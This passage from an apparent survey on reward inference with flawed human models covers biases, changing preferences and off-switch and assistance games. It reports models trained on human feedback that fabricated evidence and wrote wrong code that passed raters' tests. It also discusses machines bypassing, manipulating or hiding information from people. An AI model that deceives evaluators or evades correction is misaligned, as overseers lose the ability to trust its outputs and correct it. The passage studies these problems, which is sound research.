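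Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the share that was correct hardly changed. The raters also became less accurate. In one version of the experiment, their error rate on the reading questions rose from 43% to 58.5%. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the raters' approval rate rose from 41% to 65%.

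This is deceptive inflation, as defined above, relative to the untrained model. The trained models learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage, and to write programs that were wrong but passed the raters' own tests. The programming case follows the theory closely. Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. Training then improved what raters were likely to check but did little for the rest.

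The raters had access to the passage or program but lacked time, and they would probably have caught more of the errors with longer to look. The models were also far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to find.

More recently, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same framework to AI agents, whose evaluators may lack the time or ability to assess everything an agent did. *RLHS* (2025) addresses people's mistaken predictions of how an AI system's advice will work out for them, which feedback given in hindsight might reduce. Missing information also affects assistance games such as the partially observable off-switch game, where it changes when a machine should let a person switch it off.

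### Options the person never considered

People can also be unaware of some of their options, so a method that learns from demonstrations may be wrong about the choice set, the options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

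A method that assumes the wrong choice set can infer the opposite of what a person wants, even when the person chose sensibly. Suppose the woman driving home wants a short drive and knows two roads, which take 50 and 60 minutes. She takes the 50-minute road. The method starts by treating a preference for short drives and a preference for long drives as equally likely. It assumes that a ten-minute difference is worth one unit to her, whichever she prefers, and that β = 1.

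| Roads the method thinks she considered | Probability it gives to her liking short drives |
|---|---|
| 50 and 60 minutes (correct) | 73% |
| 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes | 27% |
| 30, 40 and 50 minutes | 12% |

The last case is the worst because she seems to have picked the longest road available. Adding the 60-minute road, which she avoided, weakens the false conclusion but doesn't remove it.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes. The classes depend on whether the person could have chosen the best option from the real and assumed sets combined, and on whether the assumed set leaves out real options, includes false ones, or both. The researchers excluded cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the robot could then detect the error and fall back on some safe behaviour.

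Freedman and colleagues simulated each class in four grids containing a goal worth 2 and patches of lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot inferred how that person valued lava and time. The researchers then measured regret, here the return the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Regret is negative when the error helped.

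| Was the best option open to the person? | Assumed choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Some options missing, some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because regret was very high in a few cases, with a maximum of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above. This was the only class in which the person's choice could be the worst option in the assumed set, as with the 50-minute road. In one example, a person who disliked both lava and delay had only bad routes to choose from. The robot compared the chosen route with shorter ones that crossed less lava, and concluded that the person wanted as much lava and delay as possible.

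The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets. If the robot does worse by assuming the second set when the first is correct, it does better by the same amount by assuming the first when the second is correct. The average regret is zero when both situations are equally likely, but the error can still hurt a designer who always errs in the same direction.

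Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, which makes the disastrous class less likely. This seems sensible, though a set that is too large can also do harm. They tested a case in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had considered other routes too. The person had to cross lava to reach the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided it. The robot inferred badly mistaken values, with a regret of 0.67.

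The peanut example is more troubling for this advice. The robot's only mistake is again to assume too large a set, yet it gets the shopper's tastes backwards. In the experiments, the person's choice was never the worst option in a set that was merely too large, because the set also contained the options the person had rejected. The shopper noticed only one packet, so the robot's set contained nothing she had rejected.

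All these people were simulated, and in the main experiments Freedman and colleagues drew the choice sets at random. Real oversights have causes, such as packaging, habit or the order of items on a shelf. The robot's errors would therefore be systematic, and watching more shopping trips would not correct them. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could instead watch for implausible choices and ask the person what the options were.

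## What happens when people misjudge the task, plan badly or change?

People can see everything relevant and still choose badly, because they misjudge what their actions will do or don't think far enough ahead. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe many such biases as changes to the calculation that an ideal planner would make. The ideal planner gives each state a value V, the best expected return available from there:

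V(state) = max over actions of Σ P(new state) × (reward + γ × V(new state))

P is the real probability of each new state after the action, and γ is the discount factor. The planner starts with a rough guess at V and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing much. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

| Bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n, then rescales them to add up to 1 |
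| Optimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales |
| Myopia (discounting) | Uses too low a value of γ |
| Myopia (short horizon) | Stops after h repetitions, so nothing more than h steps away counts |
| Loss aversion | Shrinks large gains and losses, and gives losses extra weight |
| Duration neglect | Counts the best moment instead of the total |

If a jump succeeds 80% of the time, someone with an illusion of control of n = 2 plans as if it succeeded 94% of the time. Optimism distorts probabilities according to how good an outcome is rather than how likely it is. At ω = 1, an optimist treats a 50% chance of getting 1 instead of 0 as a 73% chance.

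### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments. They gave an inference method the person's bias and used it to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion made inference more accurate, at some strength of the bias, than perfect rationality did. The researchers had expected the reward functions of perfectly rational people to be the easiest to infer.

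An ideal planner often does the same thing under many different reward functions. If one action is worth either 1 or 3 and the alternative is worth 0, an ideal planner always takes the action, so its choices don't show which value is right. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the action 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3, so how often they take it helps show which value is right.

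Short-sightedness can be informative too. In one simulation, a person walks on a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with a hole and two reward squares. One square is worth 4, and the other is worth either 1 or 0. An ideal planner detours around the hole towards the larger reward in both cases. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A method that knows about the short horizon can therefore learn the smaller reward's value from this person's route, which it could not do from the ideal planner's.

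The same bias misleads a method that doesn't account for it. Suppose the person looks at most four steps ahead and heads for the reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is more than four steps away. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats this as a choice between both rewards, so it infers that the bottom one can't be worth much less than the top one, even though the top one could be worth four times as much.

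Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann rationality for everyone harmed inference far more than any difference between correctly modelled biases did. Inference could even be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. With 64 equally likely reward functions, the true one starts with a probability of 1.6%, and misleading evidence can push it well below that. Some of this harm may come from overconfidence, because the researchers set β, the assumed degree of rationality, to 10. Bajgar and colleagues' results suggest that a lower β would have done less harm.

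A method that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did a method that treated a short horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's worst case for errors in the discount factor, but they concern average performance in small environments.

In a driving simulation, the method had to work out which of four equally likely weights a driver put on keeping up speed, which takes 2 bits of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, those who planned five steps ahead about 0.8, and those who planned seven steps ahead almost nothing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, however much they cared about speed, while the more short-sighted ones drove off the road to overtake if they cared about it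 enough.

Bad driving is still a poor example to copy. A system that only has to repeat the same task can imitate an ideal driver without knowing the reward function. The extra information about the reward function helps when the system has to act in a new setting. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot. But all the people in their study were simulated, each with one known bias, whereas real people have a mixture of biases that nobody knows exactly.

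### Temptation

The discount factor used so far shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay, so the mere passage of time never reverses a preference between two future rewards. People's preferences do reverse. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use hyperbolic discounting instead, which multiplies a reward at delay d by

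1 / (1 + k × d)

where k sets how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and d is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100.

People may or may not foresee such changes of mind. Evans and colleagues imagine two women, Alice and Beth, who have the same tastes and walk to lunch from the same place. They can go to a vegetarian café or to either of two identical donut stores. The short route to the café passes the second donut store, and a longer one avoids it. Suppose the café is worth 24 to each of them, donuts are worth 10, and k = 1 per step (these numbers are invented).

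| Where she is | Option | Steps away | Value to her now |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nearest donut store | 2 | 3.3 |
| At the start | Café by the short route | 5 | 4.0 |
| At the start | Café by the long route | 6 | 3.4 |
| Outside the second donut store | Donuts | 0 | 10 |
| Outside the second donut store | Café | 2 | 8 |

Alice is naive, meaning that she expects to go on ranking her options as she does now. She takes the short route to the café, but when she reaches the second donut store, she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and predicts that she would go in too if she took that route. The donuts there are three steps away and worth only 2.5 to her now, so she takes the long route and eats at the café.

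A standard method would infer that Alice prefers donuts and Beth prefers the café, although their tastes are identical. It would also have to treat part of each walk as noise, because Alice should have gone to the nearest store if she wanted donuts, and Beth should have taken the short route if she wanted the café.

Evans and colleagues' method instead compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and foresight by how likely each makes the observed walks. In one test, a person ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The method gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, and who also had no way of knowing the right answer, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

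Other explanations are possible. Beth might have taken the long route to reach a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. When judges knew nothing about the walkers' tastes or beliefs, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

The method also treats Alice's undiscounted values as what she really wants, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This assumption seems right for Evans and colleagues' example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, but it is less obviously right for someone who enjoys an unplanned donut.

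### False beliefs about what actions do

A driver who skids on an icy road may have steered sensibly for the dry road they thought they were on. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) therefore estimate what a person thinks each action does, then infer the person's rewards using those beliefs instead of the real transition function.

Like Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1, their method starts with tasks whose rewards are known and looks for beliefs that would make the person's actions in those tasks nearly optimal. With only one training task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour. Tasks with different goals rule out this explanation.

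Reddy and colleagues simulated people on a 7-by-7 grid who had mixed up their controls and might press "left" when they should have pressed "down". Standard IRL failed to learn their rewards, but succeeded when given the beliefs that the new method had estimated. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

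Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. Their play best suited a slower game with weaker forces, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that worked out where each command would have taken the craft in this imagined game, then chose the real command that would bring it closest to that point. With the assistant, players landed safely more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The assistant had learned from earlier participants, so most players probably shared the misjudgement.

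This shows that using the estimated beliefs helped players, but the study didn't test whether those beliefs lead to the right reward function. The players may not have held them, since someone who understands gravity but reacts slowly would also look more competent in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too complicated. The difference could matter if players had more time to think, which may help a slow planner but won't correct a false belief.

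### Limited planning effort

Boltzmann rationality treats bad planning as noise around the true values. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that this ignores how hard those values are to work out. In their example, a walker in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, and goes to it when the route is easy to find. When the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, the walker settles for the blue one. The Boltzmann model can't explain the difference, because the values of the two routes haven't changed.

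Jacob and colleagues model each person as having a planning budget, such as the number of steps the person looks ahead. In the maze, a walker with a budget of five considers every position within five moves, estimates each position's value from its distance to each exit, and usually moves towards the best one. The method infers the budgets and the value of each exit together. This takes little extra computing, because a search twenty steps deep already includes every shallower search.

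For five simulated walkers with budgets from 1 to 20, this method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. The test favoured the method because the walkers planned exactly as it assumed. On records of real people playing chess and describing colours to each other, it matched or beat the Boltzmann model, and the budgets it inferred were related to players' skill. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) adds replanning by assuming that people search up to a budget, carry out the partial plan they have found, and then plan again.

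How far people look ahead also depends on the situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway, and lets their foresight vary from moment to moment. Compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, correct predictions rose from 54.9% to 64.7% for the pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for the drivers, but the learned reward function stayed consistent with the standard method's. So a better model of planning can improve predictions without changing the inferred values much. We can't tell whether those values needed changing, because nobody knows these people's true reward functions.

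People also simplify a task by leaving things out of their plans. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tended to overlook ice, traffic cones or parked cars, then tried to infer these tendencies from the way they drove. Their method was better at detecting a tendency to ignore cones, where the penalty for a collision was 10, than a tendency to ignore parked cars, where it was 100. In their model, a big enough danger usually gets a driver's attention whatever the driver's habits, which makes a tendency to overlook serious dangers harder to infer.

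### People who are still learning

These methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but people often learn what they like by trying things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what a system can infer about someone's taste in films if it sees which films they choose but not how much they enjoy them.

A weak assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their regret grows more slowly than the number of choices they make. Regret here is the total enjoyment they have lost by not always choosing the best kind of film. If the regret after T choices is √T, it is 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per film falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

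The system can then do almost as well as the person by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. If enjoyment ranges from 0 to 1, its total loss is at most the person's regret plus 1. But it may learn nothing about the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers from the start has no regret whether they would find all other films worthless or just as good, so the system can't tell which is true and would have no basis for choosing another film if it ran out of thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its average error in the full reward function will shrink, however long it observes the person.

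A stronger assumption recovers the missing information. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann rule, using their current estimates of how much they like each kind of film, and these estimates approach the truth. The person then keeps choosing inferior films now and then, and the system can work out values from how often each kind appears:

value of A − value of B ≈ (1 / β) × log(choices of A / choices of B)

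With β = 1, someone who has watched 70 thrillers and 20 comedies values thrillers about 1.25 more than comedies. Early choices are misleading because the person didn't yet know their own tastes, but later choices gradually outweigh them. If the total error in the person's estimates grows like √T, the system's total error grows only a little faster, like √(T log T), so its average error tends to zero.

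This guarantee is weak for films the person rarely chooses, and it applies only once they have tried every kind. It also requires the system to know β. Most importantly, it assumes that people never stop choosing films they know they like less, and that how often they choose them reveals exactly how much less they like them. Someone who finds a favourite and sticks to it is closer to the no-regret case, where the system learns only what the favourite is.

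### Values that change

Someone who discovers that they like thrillers may have liked them all along, but people can also come to like something because a system keeps showing it to them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

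In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at 100. No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting Bob is worthwhile for any such system that plans at least three steps ahead.

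Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Similar existing methods | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | RLHF | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving of |
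| The person at the start | Learning a reward function once, then maximising it | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Some proposals for recommender systems | Gives up on helping people to improve on that course |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they change | None | May leave the system able to do very little |
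| The person now, ignoring the future | RLHF for single replies; short-sighted recommender systems | Can favour clickbait |
| One version that the designers choose | Correcting for cognitive biases | Designers have to decide which version is right |
| Every version the person could become | None | Often allows only inaction |

RLHF appears twice because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, and because training often considers only one reply at a time. These matches are approximate. Evans and colleagues' method belongs in the row for a version that designers choose, because it serves Alice according to the judgments she would make without discounting.

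A system that serves a person's original wishes can still have an incentive to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

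Limiting how far ahead the system plans is only a partial remedy. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because his first rating is −100. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and erodes the user's trust later, so a system with a short planning horizon chooses it even when one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal, in the last row, allows the system to act only if every version of the person would rate the results at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Yet the numbers would be the same if Bob began by disliking opera and the system taught him to love it. Many people would consider that a benefit, so the formal description isn't enough to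 tell manipulation from education.

Better data wouldn't solve the problem either, because the analysis already assumes full knowledge of all the reward functions and how the system's actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, since people help each other acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when a person changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one person to a population, where the effect of aligning systems closely with current values also depends on how society is changing and who influences whom.

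Several of these objectives compare the system's effects with what would have happened without it. *Constructive Alignment* accepts this comparison as a way to limit manipulation, but considers it inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course. If someone is becoming addicted, a system that lets their preferences develop naturally will do nothing to prevent the addiction.

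## Does an assistant still help and accept correction when its model of the person is wrong?

An assistant with a wrong model of the person may pursue the wrong goal, but people can limit the damage if they can stop it in time. In an assistance game, however, the assistant accepts correction only when it predicts that correction will serve the person, and it bases that prediction on the same model that may be wrong.

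### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this problem to a single decision. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. It can do one of three things:

- Act at once, which is worth U. Disabling its off switch would be one way to do this.
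- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the machine's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average under the machine's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

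The first theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" covers a rational person, who allows every good action and blocks every bad one. The machine's incentive to wait for this person's decision is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. This is true even if the machine is almost sure that the action is good, because a rational person blocks only harmful actions. A corollary is that if the machine is certain of the action's value, U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. The machine then has nothing to learn from the person, so even a small chance of a mistaken decision is a reason not to wait.

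### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and asking a perfect judge is worth 0.9. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the action is worth, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.9 − 1.3e

This is more than 0.5 only if the person errs less than about 31% of the time.

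Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the Boltzmann model for the person's mistakes, so that π(U) = sigmoid(β × U). (Their β measures irrationality and equals 1 divided by the β used here.) In the example, asking a Boltzmann-rational person is worthwhile as long as β is above about 0.47. At that value, the person blocks 38% of the good actions but allows only 13% of the harmful ones, which have higher stakes.

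When the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² × average slope of π − |μ| × probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess

The slope of π measures how strongly the person's decision responds to what the action is worth. The machine therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person is discerning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

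The machine needs an estimate of how reliable the person is, and that estimate may be wrong.

| Person's real error rate | Rate the machine assumes | What the machine does | Average value | Value of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | Acts at once | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 10% | Asks | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Distrusting a good judge loses more on average here than trusting a poor one. Asking also makes harm less likely with either judge. Acting at once does harm 10% of the time, while asking someone who errs 40% of the time does harm 4% of the time. When harmful actions are rare, trusting a poor judge can lose more than distrusting a good one. If only 2% of actions were harmful, and the good judge erred 5% of the time and the poor one 40%, wrongly distrusting the person would lose 0.03 and wrongly trusting them would lose 0.34.

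Overconfidence about the action has a similar effect to distrust of the person. A machine that gives the action a 99% chance of being good will ask only people who err less than 4% of the time. But designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it then has no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

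Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. Their result shows that a single error rate isn't enough. The machine needs to know how often the person blocks good actions and how often they allow bad ones. In the example, asking pays if

0.9 × share of good actions blocked < 0.4 × share of bad actions blocked

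A machine could measure a person's overall accuracy correctly and still make the wrong choice about whether to ask them. Suppose 90% of the machine's proposed actions are good. Someone who blocks every bad action and 40% of the good ones is wrong 36% of the time, yet is worth asking. Another person, who blocks only 10% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones, is wrong less often, at 13.5% of the time, but is not worth asking.

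### Should the machine follow orders?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to follow each one. The machine estimates the person's reward function from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. If the person is perfectly rational, the best policy is to always obey. If the person sometimes orders the wrong thing, a machine with a correct human model can do better by disobeying mistaken orders. This advantage eventually becomes larger the more mistakes the person makes, but it also takes longer to appear because each order is weaker evidence of the reward function.

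A wrong value of β doesn't change what the machine does if it acts on the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable, because the error only rescales the rewards, as in Skalse and Abate's theorem. The same error can mislead a machine that also takes account of its initial expectations, even though using them gives the best policy when the human model is correct.

An assistant does worse when its model of the person leaves out something they care about than when it includes something irrelevant. For example, a machine might choose between a slow, a medium and a fast fan using a model that includes speed but not noise. The person orders the medium fan because it is the quietest. No preference about speed alone explains this order, since anyone who likes speed should want the fast fan and anyone who dislikes it should want the slow one. The machine will therefore never buy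 the medium fan. In simulations, machines that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blind obedience. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

In one proposed test, the machine obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A machine with the right features almost always would have. If it often wouldn't have, some features are probably missing, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did little harm when they weren't.

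*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that such tests can miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) Suppose a machine represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person keeps ordering the good one, so the machine's predictions seem perfect. Once the test is over, the machine carries out the bad action every time.

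### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its File Deletion Game, a machine has some code that might delete files the person no longer wants. The person knows their operating system but not the kind of code, and the machine knows only the kind of code. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

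| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The person then does best to allow code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and block it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average. This earns an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The two do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which earns (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The best plan therefore has the machine bypass a perfectly rational person half the time. A machine that wrongly assumed the person could see the code would always ask, and would earn 1 instead of 7/4.

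Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, or if the machine can tell them all of it. The machine never needs to ask if the person has no relevant information that it lacks. Telling the person more does not always make the machine ask more often. The researchers found a counterexample with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, where all six combinations are equally likely.

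| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, they block everything on version 1, and the machine does best by always asking. If they see the full number, they still block code on 1.0, where type B would be a disaster, but allow it on 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. This improves the results for type B, but both decisions are wrong for type A, which is worth 1 on version 1.0 and −2 on version 1.1. The machine therefore does better to run type A code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the machine asks half as often.

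The same happens if the person infers nothing from being asked. Garber and colleagues also found cases where adding one message to those the machine can send changes it from always asking to almost never asking. These results all assume that the person is rational and that asking carries no penalty.

A machine that has more information than the person may also be able to control what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked when a machine that shares the person's goals would hide information from them. RLHF can train a system to hide error messages, but a machine in an assistance game often has a reason to reveal them. Suppose an installation works half the time, and the person must then decide whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed.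 Without a log, the person should skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, they can run it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the machine turns logging on.

But Emmons and colleagues also found three reasons for a machine to hide information from the person it is helping. If it can't tell the person which versions of a program are compatible, it may remove the incompatible ones from the list. It may also disguise options to learn the person's tastes. For example, a choice between two similar computers reveals little about whether the person would prefer a very different kind, so the machine makes one of the two look like that kind. These first two reasons disappear if the machine and the person can communicate freely.

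The third reason, that people make mistakes, depends heavily on the human model. In one example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the machine hides the manual. A perfectly rational person would average 4 with either.

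The difference arises because a Boltzmann-rational person is careless when little is at stake, and they can learn from the manual when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is also easier to misread because it is more complicated, but the formula has no term for length or difficulty. If real people choose just as carefully when they know the stakes are small, the machine withholds information for no benefit.

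### Is the person doing the task or teaching?

People may try to teach a machine that is learning from them, as in the earlier example of the paperclips and staples, or they may simply do the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call the first behaviour pedagogic and the second literal, and ask which is safer for the machine to assume.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes there is a 67% probability that grass is forbidden, but if it assumes they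 are teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking to the goal.

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in any game where person and machine share the same payoff. From best to worst, though some may tie, the pairs are:

1. A teacher with a robot that assumes teaching
2. A teacher with a literal robot
3. A literal person with a literal robot
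4. A literal person with a robot that assumes teaching

The proof is short. The first pair does at least as well as the second because its robot is the best response to a teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because teaching means doing what helps a literal robot. The third does at least as well as the fourth because a literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

They then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did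 with people who were teaching. It also did no better than the literal robot when people were trying to teach.

The robot that assumed teaching did better with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model assumed, so real teachers must differ from the model. The literal model was a better fit for about 30% of the people asked to teach. Simulating this mixture cut the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching by about ten percentage points, to 90%, but hardly changed the literal robot's accuracy. The mixture doesn't fully explain the result with real people, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to differences they couldn't identify.

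Giving the robot a model that predicted people better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a better model of behaviour can be worse for inferring goals. In their example, the machine assumes that two goals are equally common when one is twice as common. The worse model's error happens to offset this mistake, so correcting only the model of behaviour makes the inferences worse.

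*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defends the assumption that the person is teaching because it gives the person more control. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become shape A or shape B. For A, the next block has to go on the side. For B, it can go on the side or on top. A literal robot that sees a block on the side doubles its odds for A, because someone building B would have put it there only half the time. If the robot initially gave A a probability below one third, B is still more likely after the doubling, so the robot builds B whatever the person does.

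A robot that assumes teaching reads a side block as a clear request for A, since someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top. Suppose people want A 25% of the time, and the robot knows this. The chance that it builds the right shape is then:

| Robot | Literal person | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes literal behaviour | 75% | 75% |
| Assumes teaching | 62.5% | 100% |

The literal robot has the better worst case, which fits Milli and Dragan's ranking. But if half of all people teach, the other robot is right more often on average, 81% of the time compared with 75%. A literal person who gets the wrong shape from that robot can also learn to signal more clearly next time, while nobody who wants shape A can get it from the literal robot. The choice therefore depends partly on whether people will use the robot often enough to learn how it interprets them.

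### A larger test

Most earlier work on assistance games considered only a small number of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach on a house-building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. With AssistanceZero, their training method, the assistant learns to predict both the goal and the person's next action, then searches ahead for helpful moves.

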